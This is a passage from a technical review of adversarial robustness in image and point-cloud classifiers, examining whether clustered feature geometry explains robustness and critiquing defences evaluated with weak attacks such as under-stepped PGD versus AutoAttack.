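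Wei and colleagues' measure starts from the score of class i, which is the sum of each penultimate-layer unit's activation times its weight for that class. For each class, they averaged these per-unit contributions over attacked test images of that class, which gave one vector per class. They then computed the cosine between the vectors for every ordered pair of different classes and added up the positive values. They call this sum "class attribution similarity". With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so it can't exceed 90.

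The table gives this similarity and robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks at three points in training.

| Point in training | Similarity, budget 8/255 | Similarity, 12/255 | Similarity, 16/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 12/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Most robust epoch | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
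| Last epoch | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

With a budget of 8/255, the average similarity per pair fell from 0.28 at the most robust epoch to 0.10 at the end of training. Wei and colleagues conclude that the networks first learn both cross-class and class-specific patterns, then drop the cross-class ones to reduce the training loss further, and that this makes them less robust on new images. They found the same decline on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget, and in a vision transformer. With a budget of 2/255, which causes little robust overfitting, the similarity hardly changed.

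Cross-class patterns can't be the whole explanation, though, because at every budget in the table, the last epoch has lower similarity than epoch 10 but higher robust accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also analyse a three-class model in which training discards a useful pattern. Each class has one pattern of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A pattern has mean μ and standard deviation σ where it is present and is zero elsewhere. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific patterns and $w_2$ to shared ones. Against any one rival class, the average lead of the correct class under the worst perturbation is

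$$(w_1+w_2)(\mu-2\varepsilon),$$

and the standard deviation of this lead is $\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$. Giving both kinds of pattern equal weight therefore raises the ratio of lead to noise by a factor of √2 compared with ignoring the shared ones.

The training loss in the model, however, counts only the strongest rival. Each of the two rivals lacks a different shared pattern, so the weaker of these two patterns determines the loss. Its average value is $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, and training sets $w_2$ to zero once the budget exceeds

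$$\varepsilon_0=\frac12\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\right).$$

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.36. A budget of 0.4 exceeds it, so training gives the shared patterns no weight, and the correct class outscores a given rival class 65.5% of the time. Equal weights would raise this to 71.4%.

Soft labels, which give some probability to classes other than the correct one, raise the threshold in this model. In real networks, Wei and colleagues used a teacher network's predictions as soft labels. With these labels, the similarity differed little between the most robust epoch and the last, and the networks had less robust overfitting.

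These results don't directly measure how close the clusters are, because the similarity measure depends on which units the network uses. For example, suppose two classes have feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each class's weight vector equals its feature vector. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives the contribution lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. Rotating the features and weights together by 45 degrees changes both lists to (0.5, 0.5) and raises the similarity to 1, although every distance and score stays the same. In a real network, the units do have some meaning of their own, since activation functions act on each one separately.

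The timing is evidence against tight clusters as the source of robustness. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 was most robust at epoch 108 of 200. The simplex that Su and colleagues measured forms much later, when the network fits every attacked training image. If tighter clusters protected new images, robust accuracy should not have peaked so early.

### Large pretrained encoders

Much less is known about large encoders that learn from many kinds of data. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, studied three encoders that map images, sound and other inputs into one feature space. These encoders assign an input to the class whose centre has the highest cosine similarity to the input's feature vector. The centres are fixed and can come from text descriptions, so they are not class means in this report's sense.

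The encoders were highly vulnerable. On ImageNet, AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 reduced the accuracy of one encoder, UniBind, from 82.9% to 4.0%. The average cosine between an image's features and the centre of its own class fell from 0.34 to 0.20.

To make UniBind more robust, Liao and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a small network (a head) on its output. They first trained the head to reproduce clean features, then trained it on attacked inputs with one of three losses. These pull attacked features towards their clean versions, towards fixed class centres, or towards other features of the same class. All three losses encourage some kind of alignment, so this experiment can't show whether clusters form without that encouragement.

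The table gives the average cosine to the correct class centre, followed by accuracy, for the loss that uses fixed centres. The thermal images have two classes, "person" and "background", and the sounds have 50.

| Input and model | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, UniBind | 0.10; 72.9% | 0.10; 8.9% | 0.12; 1.6% | 0.14; 0.2% |
| Thermal, with trained head | 0.51; 74.5% | 0.43; 93.0% | 0.37; 97.6% | 0.38; 98.6% |
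| Sound, UniBind | 0.28; 70.6% | 0.12; 7.7% | 0.09; 3.2% | 0.05; 1.5% |
| Sound, with trained head | 0.45; 40.1% | 0.47; 35.4% | 0.50; 45.6% | 0.53; 48.3% |

The paper's main text describes these cosines as similarities between clean and attacked features, but the table's caption describes them as similarities to the class centre. The caption must be right, because a clean feature vector's cosine with itself would be 1.

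A measure of restored clusters must compare a feature's distance to the correct class with its distance to the other classes, because similarity to the correct class centre can rise even when classification fails. On the thermal images, the strongest attack raised this similarity from 0.10 to 0.14 in the original encoder, while accuracy fell to 0.2%. Almost all the attacked features were even closer to a wrong class centre.

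The high accuracies with the trained head don't establish robustness. An attacker with full access to the system could leave every image unchanged, so accuracy under a proper attack can't exceed accuracy on clean images. Here accuracy rises from 74.5% on clean images to 98.6% under attack, so the attacks weren't effective against the encoder and head together. Liao and colleagues generated the training attacks in advance. With only two classes, a head that detects traces of these attacks can do well by reversing the encoder's answer.

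The same problem affects the t-SNE map, in which attacked thermal images form compact clusters after training. On ImageNet, where reversing the answer isn't possible, the head raised accuracy under 8/255 attacks only from 0.3% to 4.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 63.8%.

### Whether robust training "restores" clusters

Adversarial training changes the whole network so that an attack moves features less in the first place. It is therefore more accurate to say that it keeps features in their class clusters than that it restores them, and even that is true of every image only on the training set. "Restores" better describes a head added to a frozen encoder, which, if it works, brings features back after an attack has moved them out of their clusters.

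Adversarial training also doesn't return features to the arrangement found in a standard network. The evidence of compression and grouping suggests that class means in a robust network can be closer together and less evenly spaced, and that attacked features spread more widely around them. A defence that forced attacked features back to a standard network's class means would aim for an arrangement that adversarial training doesn't produce.

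Robust accuracy requires some grouping by class, but the TRADES networks are the best evidence that it does not require tight clusters. This evidence would be stronger if it included the distance from each attacked feature to the nearest decision boundary, divided by how far the attack can move that feature. A network could have loose clusters and still be robust if the attack cannot move features far enough to cross between them.

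## Training that forces features into clusters

Adversarial training produces clusters as a by-product, so it can't show whether the clusters make a network robust. A more direct test is to add a term to the training loss that forces features into clusters, then measure robust accuracy. If clustering causes robustness, robust accuracy should rise even without adversarial training. Some studies use a clustering term alone, while others add one to adversarial training, where a gain shows only that clustering improves a method that already works.

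### Triplets of clean and attacked images

Mao and colleagues, whose maps showed attacked trucks among clean birds, responded with a triplet loss. Each triplet contains an attacked image x′, a clean image x⁺ of the same true class and a clean image x⁻ of another class. The loss is

$$\big[D(h(x'),h(x^+)) - D(h(x'),h(x^-)) + m\big]_+,\qquad D(u,v)=1-\frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The loss disappears once the attacked feature vector is closer to its own class than to the other class by at least the margin m. With m = 0.2, for example, distances of 0.3 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.1, and distances of 0.3 and 0.6 give none.

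Mao and colleagues added this term to ordinary adversarial training, along with a penalty on the length of feature vectors. They chose x⁻ as the nearest image of another class in a random batch, because most such images are already far enough away to contribute nothing to the term.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with 20 random restarts rose from 45.21% with adversarial training alone to 50.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.14% to 86.21%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose only from 19.25% to 20.47%, and clean accuracy fell from 44.77% to 40.89%. The gain depended on the choice of x⁻. With a random x⁻, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 49.94% under a single run of PGD but only 45.55% with 20 restarts, so almost none of the gain remained under the stronger attack.

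The full method still showed a gain in an independent test. Croce and Hein measured 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack for the triplet network and 44.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture.

It is less clear that tighter clusters produced this gain. Mao and colleagues took the attacked images that fooled each network, measured their average distance to clean images of the predicted class, and divided this by the average distance among those clean images. A ratio of 1 means that the attacked images are, on average, as close to the wrong class's clean images as those images are to each other. On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss raised the ratio only from 1.053 to 1.093. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratio hardly changed, although robust accuracy rose slightly. The measure leaves out attacked images that the network classified correctly, on which the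 loss may have had more effect.

### Separated polytopes

*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) makes the stronger claim that adversarial examples arise mainly because different classes lie close together in feature space. It reports that separating the classes gives robustness even without adversarial training.

Their argument starts from the set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach from one image within a given perturbation budget, which they call the image's adversarial polytope. Suppose every vector in this set lies within λ of its centre. If the centres for images of different classes are more than 2λ apart, their sets can't overlap, and a suitable boundary between them would withstand every attack within the budget.

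To separate the classes, they gave each class a trainable centre $c_j$ and added the following loss for an image with feature vector h and label y:

$$\|h-c_y\| - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\big(\|h-c_j\|+\|c_y-c_j\|\big).$$

The first term pulls the feature vector towards its own centre. The others push it away from the wrong centres and push the centres apart.

The guarantee depends on λ, but the loss doesn't include it. If every feature vector equals its centre and all the centres are a distance D apart, the loss is −2D. Doubling all the features and centres lowers the loss to −4D, but it also doubles λ, so an attacker can cross between classes as easily as before. Training can therefore keep reducing this loss by enlarging the features, without making the network more robust.

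Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths of a ResNet-110, alongside cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, they report these accuracies:

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% |
| With polytope loss | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| With polytope loss and adversarial training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% |

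Even in Mustafa and colleagues' own tests, clustering alone did worse than adversarial training alone. With a budget of 0.02, the polytope loss gave 39.3% accuracy under PGD, against 48.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy also depended on which layers the loss was applied to, and was 13.56% at the larger budget when only the penultimate layer was used. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which fixes its class centres before training, likewise notes that Mustafa and colleagues' separation term wasn't enough without similar constraints on hidden layers.

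### How gradient masking can imitate robustness

PGD needs useful gradients to find an adversarial perturbation. Under gradient masking, a network's gradients are zero or misleading, so the attack fails and the features stay in their clusters, even though a successful perturbation exists within the budget.

A loss that spreads the classes apart can cause this by producing very large scores. If three classes have scores of 10, 4 and 2, the second class has a probability of about 0.0025, which is large enough to give a useful cross-entropy gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 20 doesn't change the predicted class, but it lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁵². Computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which can't represent a value that small, so the computed gradient is zero.

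Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example the value is −6/8 = −0.75, before and after the multiplication.

Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all of them:

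- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which reduces its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients.

### The polytope defence under AutoAttack

Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found the results expected without it. PGD did more damage than the one-step attack, accuracy was higher under attacks made on a different network (76.4%) than under attacks made on the defended network itself (27.2%), and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They also attacked the combined loss, using the trained centres, which lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.09%.

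AutoAttack nevertheless reduced the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0.28% at 8/255. Croce and Hein tested a publicly available network with 89.16% clean accuracy and list 32.32% as its reported robust accuracy. Neither figure matches a row in Mustafa and colleagues' tables, so it isn't certain which version they tested. The result therefore doesn't directly refute the 46.7% for the version with adversarial training.

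Part of the overestimate came from an attack with too few steps. Mustafa and colleagues started from a random point and took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε. Each input value can therefore move by at most ε in total, but the far end of its allowed range may be up to 2ε away. With a uniformly random start, half the values can't reach the end that the attack is pushing them towards, even if the gradient's sign never changes.

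Croce and Hein ran PGD with steps of the same relative size, but used 100 steps and five restarts, and accuracy was 17.04%. With steps twice the size of the perturbation budget, it was 4.39%. They describe PGD with such large steps as an informed random search, so its success suggests that the local gradient was a poor guide. Accuracy was 1.13% under the targeted DLR attack and 0.71% under FAB.

Square Attack alone left 33.91%, which explains why one of the original checks gave false reassurance. Gradient-free attacks were weaker than gradient attacks, but the gradient attacks were still much weaker than they could have been. Passing such checks can't establish robustness. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), which also organises features around class prototypes, reports checks with larger budgets, more PGD steps and restarts,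 and attacks on its combined loss. These checks are more thorough, but all still use PGD-style attacks.

AutoAttack has since become a standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted it for a public leaderboard and invited attacks designed for individual defences, because a fixed set of attacks can also overestimate robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

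*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's 8/255 perturbations are unrealistically strong and that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This matters for a system with a detector, but it doesn't show that separated features prevent misclassification within the perturbation budget.

### Fixed centres and an attack aimed at them

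A defence that Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020 tests clustering even more simply. It fixes a centre $\mu_c$ for each class before training and replaces the cross-entropy loss with the distance between an image's feature vector and the centre of its class. The network predicts the class whose centre is nearest.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined why PGD performed poorly against this network. The score of each class is minus the distance to its centre. The top score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so cross-entropy gave almost no gradient. Dividing the scores by a large constant reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The attack that worked ignored cross-entropy and minimised

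$$\|h(x+\delta)-\mu_t\|^2$$

for each wrong class t in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with a budget of 0.031.

This attack deliberately causes cluster leaping. Training had pulled clean features towards separate centres, but small pixel changes could still move them to the wrong centres. AutoAttack reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to 0.00%, although Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had left it at 89.48%. Croce and Hein also reduced the accuracy of a "kernelized manifold mapping" defence by Taghanaki and colleagues from a reported 64.25% to 0.00% on MNIST.

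### A fixed simplex for point clouds

*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from clustering alone, for networks that recognise objects from point clouds. A point cloud is a set of points on an object's surface, each with three coordinates. Attackers can move, add or delete points.

In place of an ordinary last layer, the defence uses weight vectors that form a simplex from the start. For C classes they are the columns of

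$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\;R\left(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\right).$$

The term in brackets subtracts the average of C perpendicular unit vectors from each of them. The square root restores their length to 1, and R rotates them into feature space. With 40 classes, every pair of vectors is 91.5 degrees apart.

If we set the limits on feature and weight lengths to 1, the main loss is $\tfrac12(w_y\cdot h-1)^2$, which pulls each clean feature vector towards its class's weight vector. A second loss raises the feature's cosine with its own class mean and lowers its cosine with the nearest wrong one:

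$$-\cos(h,\mu_y)+\cos(h,\mu_k).$$

Training may also adjust R, because a fixed orientation suits classes of unequal size poorly. There is no adversarial training.

The table shows average accuracy under five attacks on ModelNet40, a set of objects in 40 classes.

| Network | No defence | Adversarial training | *3D-ANC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5% | 25.3% | 78.8% |
| DGCNN | 27.2% | 28.6% | 80.9% |
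| PCT | 47.5% | 41.4% | 77.3% |

For PointNet, the simplex layer alone provided 38.1 of the 39.3 points gained. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between the silhouette score and robust accuracy across nine PointNet models. But the four models with the simplex layer have robust accuracies of 71.2% to 78.8%, while the five without it range from 25.3% to 45.4%, so the correlation largely reflects whether a model has the layer.

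The adversarial training baseline is also unusually weak, since it made two of the three networks less robust than they were with no defence. Each network was fine-tuned on clean objects and objects from one attack, then tested on other kinds of attack.

The defense helps less against the strongest attacks. Under two that preserve the object's shape, the defended DGCNN's accuracy was 31.9% and 28.4%, according to the extended version of *3D-ANC* (2025). The undefended network scored 4.8% and 2.5%, so the simplex still appears to help, but far less than the average of 80.9% suggests. PointCutMix, which trains on mixtures of objects and uses no simplex, reached 53.8% and 41.9% under the same attacks.

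All nine attacks in the study come from earlier work, and the new layer could weaken some of them without making the network robust. Many of these attacks balance a term based on the class scores against a penalty for changing the object. If the simplex layer makes the scores ten times smaller, the predictions stay the same, but the penalty counts ten times as much relative to the score term, so the attack makes smaller changes. This would inflate measured robustness, as very large scores also do.

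The defence also removes outlying points before classification. On DGCNN, this filter alone raised average accuracy only from 27.2% to 31.4%, so it can't explain the whole gain, though it may help more when combined with the simplex. A better test would be an attack that pushes features toward each wrong weight vector and accounts for the filter.

Results on images are a reason for caution, because Su and colleagues' standard networks reached a simplex without a special last layer and were still vulnerable. Perhaps the simplex helps more with point clouds, where unequal class sizes can prevent neural collapse, but results from existing attacks don't yet show whether this is a real benefit or masking.

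### Shaping features one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, control the arrangement of features in every hidden layer. They train the first layer, freeze it, train the second, and so on. Each layer minimises

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right|+\beta L,$$

where $d_F$ is the average squared distance between feature vectors of different classes, $d_B$ is the average within classes, and L is the cross-entropy of a temporary linear classifier with random, frozen weights. Training discards that classifier afterwards and fits a final one to the finished features.

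The target α is only slightly above 1. With α = 1.1, the value in the paper's theoretical example, distances between classes are about 5% longer than distances within them. If every distance equalled its average, the silhouette score would be about 0.05. Because the loss uses an absolute value, it also penalises ratios above the target, which stops classes from becoming tightly clustered. In neural collapse, by contrast, the ratio grows without limit. If this method makes networks robust, that is evidence for a controlled amount of separation rather than the tightest possible clusters.

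The theory treats training as a problem in statistical mechanics. It assigns each possible weight matrix a probability that falls as its loss or size grows, then integrates over all the weights. This leaves a probability distribution over the hidden activations that depends on the training images only through their inner products. Ren and colleagues use this distribution to predict how test error and the distance ratio vary with the amount of training data, for a network with one hidden layer that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. The predictions are compatible with their experiments.

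These predictions are about clean images. To explain robustness, the theory would also need to include how far an attack can move a feature vector compared with that vector's distance from the boundary. The main text shows the attacked digits in a t-SNE map, where the two clusters remain but the boundary becomes crowded.

The main experiments use networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. Ren and colleagues repeated them ten times and plotted accuracy against attack strength. Classifiers that read deeper layers lost accuracy more slowly than those reading earlier ones, and an ordinary network trained end to end was less robust.

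The attacks were a single gradient-sign step and Gaussian noise, both too weak to support the causal claim in the title. Noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, and the polytope defence scored 67.7% under a one-step attack but proved weak under stronger ones.

The networks also use tanh activations, which flatten for large inputs. At an input of 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.0002, and the gradient through three such layers multiplies three slopes of that size. The paper doesn't establish that its networks operate in this range. PGD with many restarts, the DLR loss and a gradient-free attack would show whether masking contributes to the result.

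The comparison also changes two things at once, because the ordinary network uses a different loss and learns all its layers together. Training layer by layer without the distance term would separate the two effects.

Ren et al. link the robustness to feature variance that falls off faster across directions than in the ordinary network. Barsbey et al. find nearly the opposite, that concentrating features in a few directions creates sensitivity that an attacker can use.

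### Clustering with and without adversarial training

Croce and Hein tested several of these defences on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, which allows a comparison under the same attacks.

| Training | Clean | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training and triplet loss | 86.21% | 49.65% | 47.41% |
| Adversarial training and fixed centres | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.48% |
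| Fixed centres only | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Polytope loss, version uncertain | 89.16% | 8.16% | 0.28% |

Clustering is not sufficient for robustness in image classifiers. Fixed centres gave no protection without adversarial training. The main evidence against this conclusion is the point-cloud results, which depend on attacks not designed for the simplex layer.

Combining fixed centres with adversarial training also made a standard attack less reliable. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy overestimated the resulting network's robustness by 13.6 points, compared with 0.7 for adversarial training alone. The network with fixed centres lost its apparent advantage under AutoAttack, although the comparison isn't exact because that network was smaller.

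The triplet loss provides the strongest evidence that clustering helps, with a gain of 3.4 points over the same architecture. Unlike the losses that failed, it acts on attacked features, so it directly penalises the network when a perturbation moves a feature vector towards another class. This supports clustering as a modest aid to adversarial training, but not the claim that tight clusters of clean features cause robustness. The network with fixed centres was trained to form such clusters and still lost all its accuracy under attack.

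## Tests that separate restored structure from superficial clustering

When a defended network classifies attacked images correctly, their features usually lie near the means of their true classes. Most of this closeness follows from how the last layer works, so it does little to explain the network's robustness.

### Why features near their class mean get the right label

Suppose that at the class mean $\mu_y$ the last layer scores class y above class k by a margin M. Moving the feature vector by a distance r changes this margin by at most $r\|w_y-w_k\|$. Every feature vector that lies closer to $\mu_y$ than

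$$\frac{M}{\|w_y-w_k\|}$$

therefore still scores higher for y than for k. Under neural collapse this is half the distance between two class means, and the network's prediction agrees with the nearest-mean rule.

*CÆNL* proves a bound on the errors of that rule for clean features, and the same argument works for attacked ones. Let W be the average squared distance from the attacked features to the clean mean of their true class, and let d be the smallest distance between two class means. A feature vector can lie nearer to a wrong mean only if it is at least d/2 from its own, so the share of such errors is at most

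$$\frac{4W}{d^2}.$$

With d = 1 and W = 0.02, at most 8% of attacked features can lie nearest to a wrong mean. Saying that attacked features stay close to their class means, relative to the gaps between those means, is therefore almost the same as saying that the network has high robust accuracy.

An explanation has to cover why the attack couldn't move the features further, which depends on how strongly the scores respond to the pixels. *CÆNL* gives a sufficient condition. Let m be the clean margin of the correct class over a rival, and let L be the most that this margin can change per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation anywhere within the budget. No attack can succeed if

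$$m > \varepsilon L$$

for every rival. Take a margin of 2 and a budget of 8/255. If L is 50, the margin can fall by at most 1.57 and the image is safe. If L is 100, it can fall by 3.1, and the condition guarantees nothing.

*CÆNL* proves with a small construction that the clean features don't determine L. Four training points lie in a square, two per class, and their first coordinate u is 1/4 for one class and 3/4 for the other. The feature that decides the class falls linearly from 0.98 at u = 1/4 to −0.98 at u = 3/4, so the boundary is at u = 1/2, 0.25 from every point. The construction then adds two narrow spikes to the feature map. A downward spike starts at u = 1/4 and reaches its full depth at 1/4 + η, and an upward spike starts at 3/4. Both spikes are zero at the training points, so the clean features, scores and loss stay the same. But adding η to u now flips all four predictions,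 and η can be arbitrarily small.

A geometric account explains robust accuracy only if it predicts something that the list of right and wrong answers doesn't already contain. Stevinson and colleagues did this for their toy networks by using the weights alone to predict the direction of the attacks that PGD later found. A measurement of features could do the same by predicting the attack budget at which a network will fail, or how it will perform under an untested attack.

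### Two networks with equally tight clusters

Common measures can easily miss the difference between restored clusters and cluster leaping. For example, suppose two networks, A and B, process 1,000 attacked images, 100 from each of ten classes. In both networks, the attacked features form ten clusters of 100, with features 1 apart within a cluster and 4 apart between clusters. The clean features of the same images form clusters of the same size in the same places.

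In network A, 90 images of each class stay in their own cluster and 10 move to the next class's cluster. In network B, every image leaves its cluster, and about 11 images from each class move to each of the other nine clusters. A targeted attack on network B, like the circular one Su and colleagues ran, can instead move all the images of each class to the next class's cluster.

When images are grouped by predicted label, the silhouette score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 in all three cases. Grouping by true label in network A gives an average score of 0.52. An image that stayed has 89 images of its class at distance 1 and ten at distance 4, an average of 1.30. Its average distance to the nearest other class is 3.70, so its score is 0.65. An image that moved scores −0.65.

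Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose clean version is among the ten clean images nearest to them in feature space.

| Measure | Network A | Network B, classes scattered | Network B, classes moved as blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette by predicted label | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Silhouette by true label | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.75 |
| Nearest-class-mean accuracy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
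| Neighbour recovery | 9% to 90% | 0% | 0% |

The silhouette by predicted label does not distinguish the networks. The silhouette by true label detects the scattered classes, but it is higher for the block attack than for network A, because each class stays together in the wrong place. Nearest-class-mean accuracy separates network A from both cases of network B, provided the means are computed from clean images. Means computed from the attacked images would move with the blocks and give 100% accuracy.

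Neighbour recovery in network A depends on how much the attack rearranges images within each cluster, which accuracy does not measure. If the 90 images that stay in each cluster barely move, recovery is 90%. If the attack reshuffles them, each has a one in ten chance of having its clean version among its ten neighbours, and recovery drops to 9%. Smaller movements are enough to reshuffle images in tighter clusters, so a network near neural collapse could classify every attacked image correctly and still have very low recovery.

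Nearest-class-mean accuracy is the best of the four measures, but here it is equivalent to robust accuracy. It is more informative to measure how far each attacked feature has moved towards the boundary. Suppose an attack moves one network's features 10% of the way to a rival mean and another's 45% of the way, with the boundary at 50%. Both networks still classify every input correctly. But if movement grows in proportion to the attack budget, the first should withstand almost five times the tested budget, and the second only about 1.1 times. A larger attack could test this forecast.

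### Displacement and neighbour recovery in 48 small networks

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, report that ranking the same defences by accuracy and by geometry can give opposite orders. They trained 48 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on 1,000 MNIST images. Three networks learned from clean images only, and the other 45 covered three kinds of adversarial training, five budgets and three random seeds.

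Each of the three kinds of training used a different attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The gradient-sign attack changes every pixel by ε. The ℓ2 attack rescales the gradient to a Euclidean length of ε. The attack that the paper calls ℓ∞ rescales the gradient until its largest entry is ε, so most pixels change by much less than ε.

Ismalej and colleagues measured displacement as the average distance between an image's clean and attacked features, divided by the median distance between two clean features. They also measured neighbour recovery, using ten neighbours. The networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under that attack. At the second-largest budget (High), they lost 8.9 percentage points, compared with 18.6 for gradient-sign training and 22.0 for ℓ2 training. Yet at the three largest budgets, they had the largest displacement (0.095, 0.153 and 0.233)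 and the lowest neighbour recovery (0.77, 0.55 and 0.30) of the defended networks.

The accuracy ranking uses each network's own attack, while the geometric ranking uses averages over all three attacks. These attacks differ greatly in strength, as the results for the High budget show.

| Attack | Average length of perturbation | Undefended | Trained on gradient sign | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on ℓ∞ |
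|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 1.33 | 29.6% | 72.1% | 68.4% | 53.1% |
| ℓ2 | 0.76 | 43.0% | 66.8% | 69.6% | 58.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.32 | 76.6% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 82.1% |

The ℓ∞ networks look most robust under their own attack because that attack is by far the weakest. Under any shared attack, they are the least accurate of the defended networks at the three largest budgets. Accuracy and geometry therefore agree when both are measured under the same attacks, as Ismalej and colleagues note. They mainly found a flaw in comparing defences on tests of unequal difficulty.

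The distances also come from a three-dimensional embedding rather than from the 64 features. Ismalej and colleagues made it with M-PHATE, a manifold learning method that builds a graph of neighbouring points and draws it in few dimensions. They linked each clean point to its attacked version with a weight of

$$e^{-(d_i/\sigma)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the two and σ is the average of these distances. If every $d_i$ were ten times as large, σ would be too, and the weights wouldn't change. The graph therefore registers the overall size of the displacement only indirectly, through changes in how the attacked features lie relative to one another.

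A point's nearest neighbours also change more easily when there are fewer dimensions. If 1,000 points evenly fill a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball that holds ten of them has a radius of about 0.22 in three dimensions and 0.79 in twenty. A shift of 0.3 would usually push a point's clean version out of its ten nearest neighbours in three dimensions, but not in twenty.

The paper's appendix gives the same measurements for the raw features, where recovery is much higher. For the undefended network under the gradient-sign attack at the High budget, recovery is 0.87 in the raw features and 0.25 in the embedding. Accuracy here is 29.6%, so most attacked images still have their clean version as a close neighbour even though the network misclassifies them. Their features apparently crossed a boundary without moving far. For the ℓ∞ networks under their own attack, recovery is 1.00 in the raw features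 and 0.84 in the embedding.

The raw displacements under each group's own attacks also remove the apparent conflict. At the High budget, the displacement is 0.072 for the ℓ∞ networks and 0.145 for the gradient-sign networks, so the group that loses less accuracy also has the smaller displacement.

One comparison suggests that displacement provides information that accuracy doesn't. Under the gradient-sign attack at the largest budget, the undefended networks lose 85.6 points of accuracy and have a displacement of 0.414 in the embedding. Networks with gradient-sign training lose 32.6 points and have a displacement of 0.206, while those with ℓ∞ training lose 72.1 points and have a displacement of 0.300. ℓ∞ training therefore achieves more than half of gradient-sign training's reduction in displacement but only a quarter of its reduction in lost accuracy. A decision boundary would produce this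 pattern, because a feature that moves less but still crosses the boundary counts as a full error. Testing that explanation would require each image's distance to the boundary, which the paper doesn't report.

The third measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the overall distributions of clean and attacked features. It can't detect cluster leaping when the clusters keep their sizes. In the example of networks A and B, each cluster holds 100 features before and after every attack, so the discrepancy would be close to zero whether 90% or none of the predictions were right.

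All these results come from single-step attacks on small networks, and stronger attacks could change the positions considerably. Within those limits, the embedding results support a modest version of the claim about robust training. No adversarially trained network had a larger displacement than the undefended one at any budget under any of the three attacks.

### What happens on the way to the final attacked image

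Another approach is to record the whole path of an attack, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) does for three small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. Two of them were trained on PGD attacks, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3% under a test budget of 0.1, but 8.4% and 68.2% at 0.2. Accuracy at the smaller budget gave almost no indication of this gap, so a geometric measure that predicted it would have explanatory value.

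The average loss along the attack path did not predict robustness. After 20 steps at a budget of 0.1, the two models' losses were 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish levels of robustness. But the curves come from the budget where the models' accuracies are also nearly equal, so we would expect similar curves.

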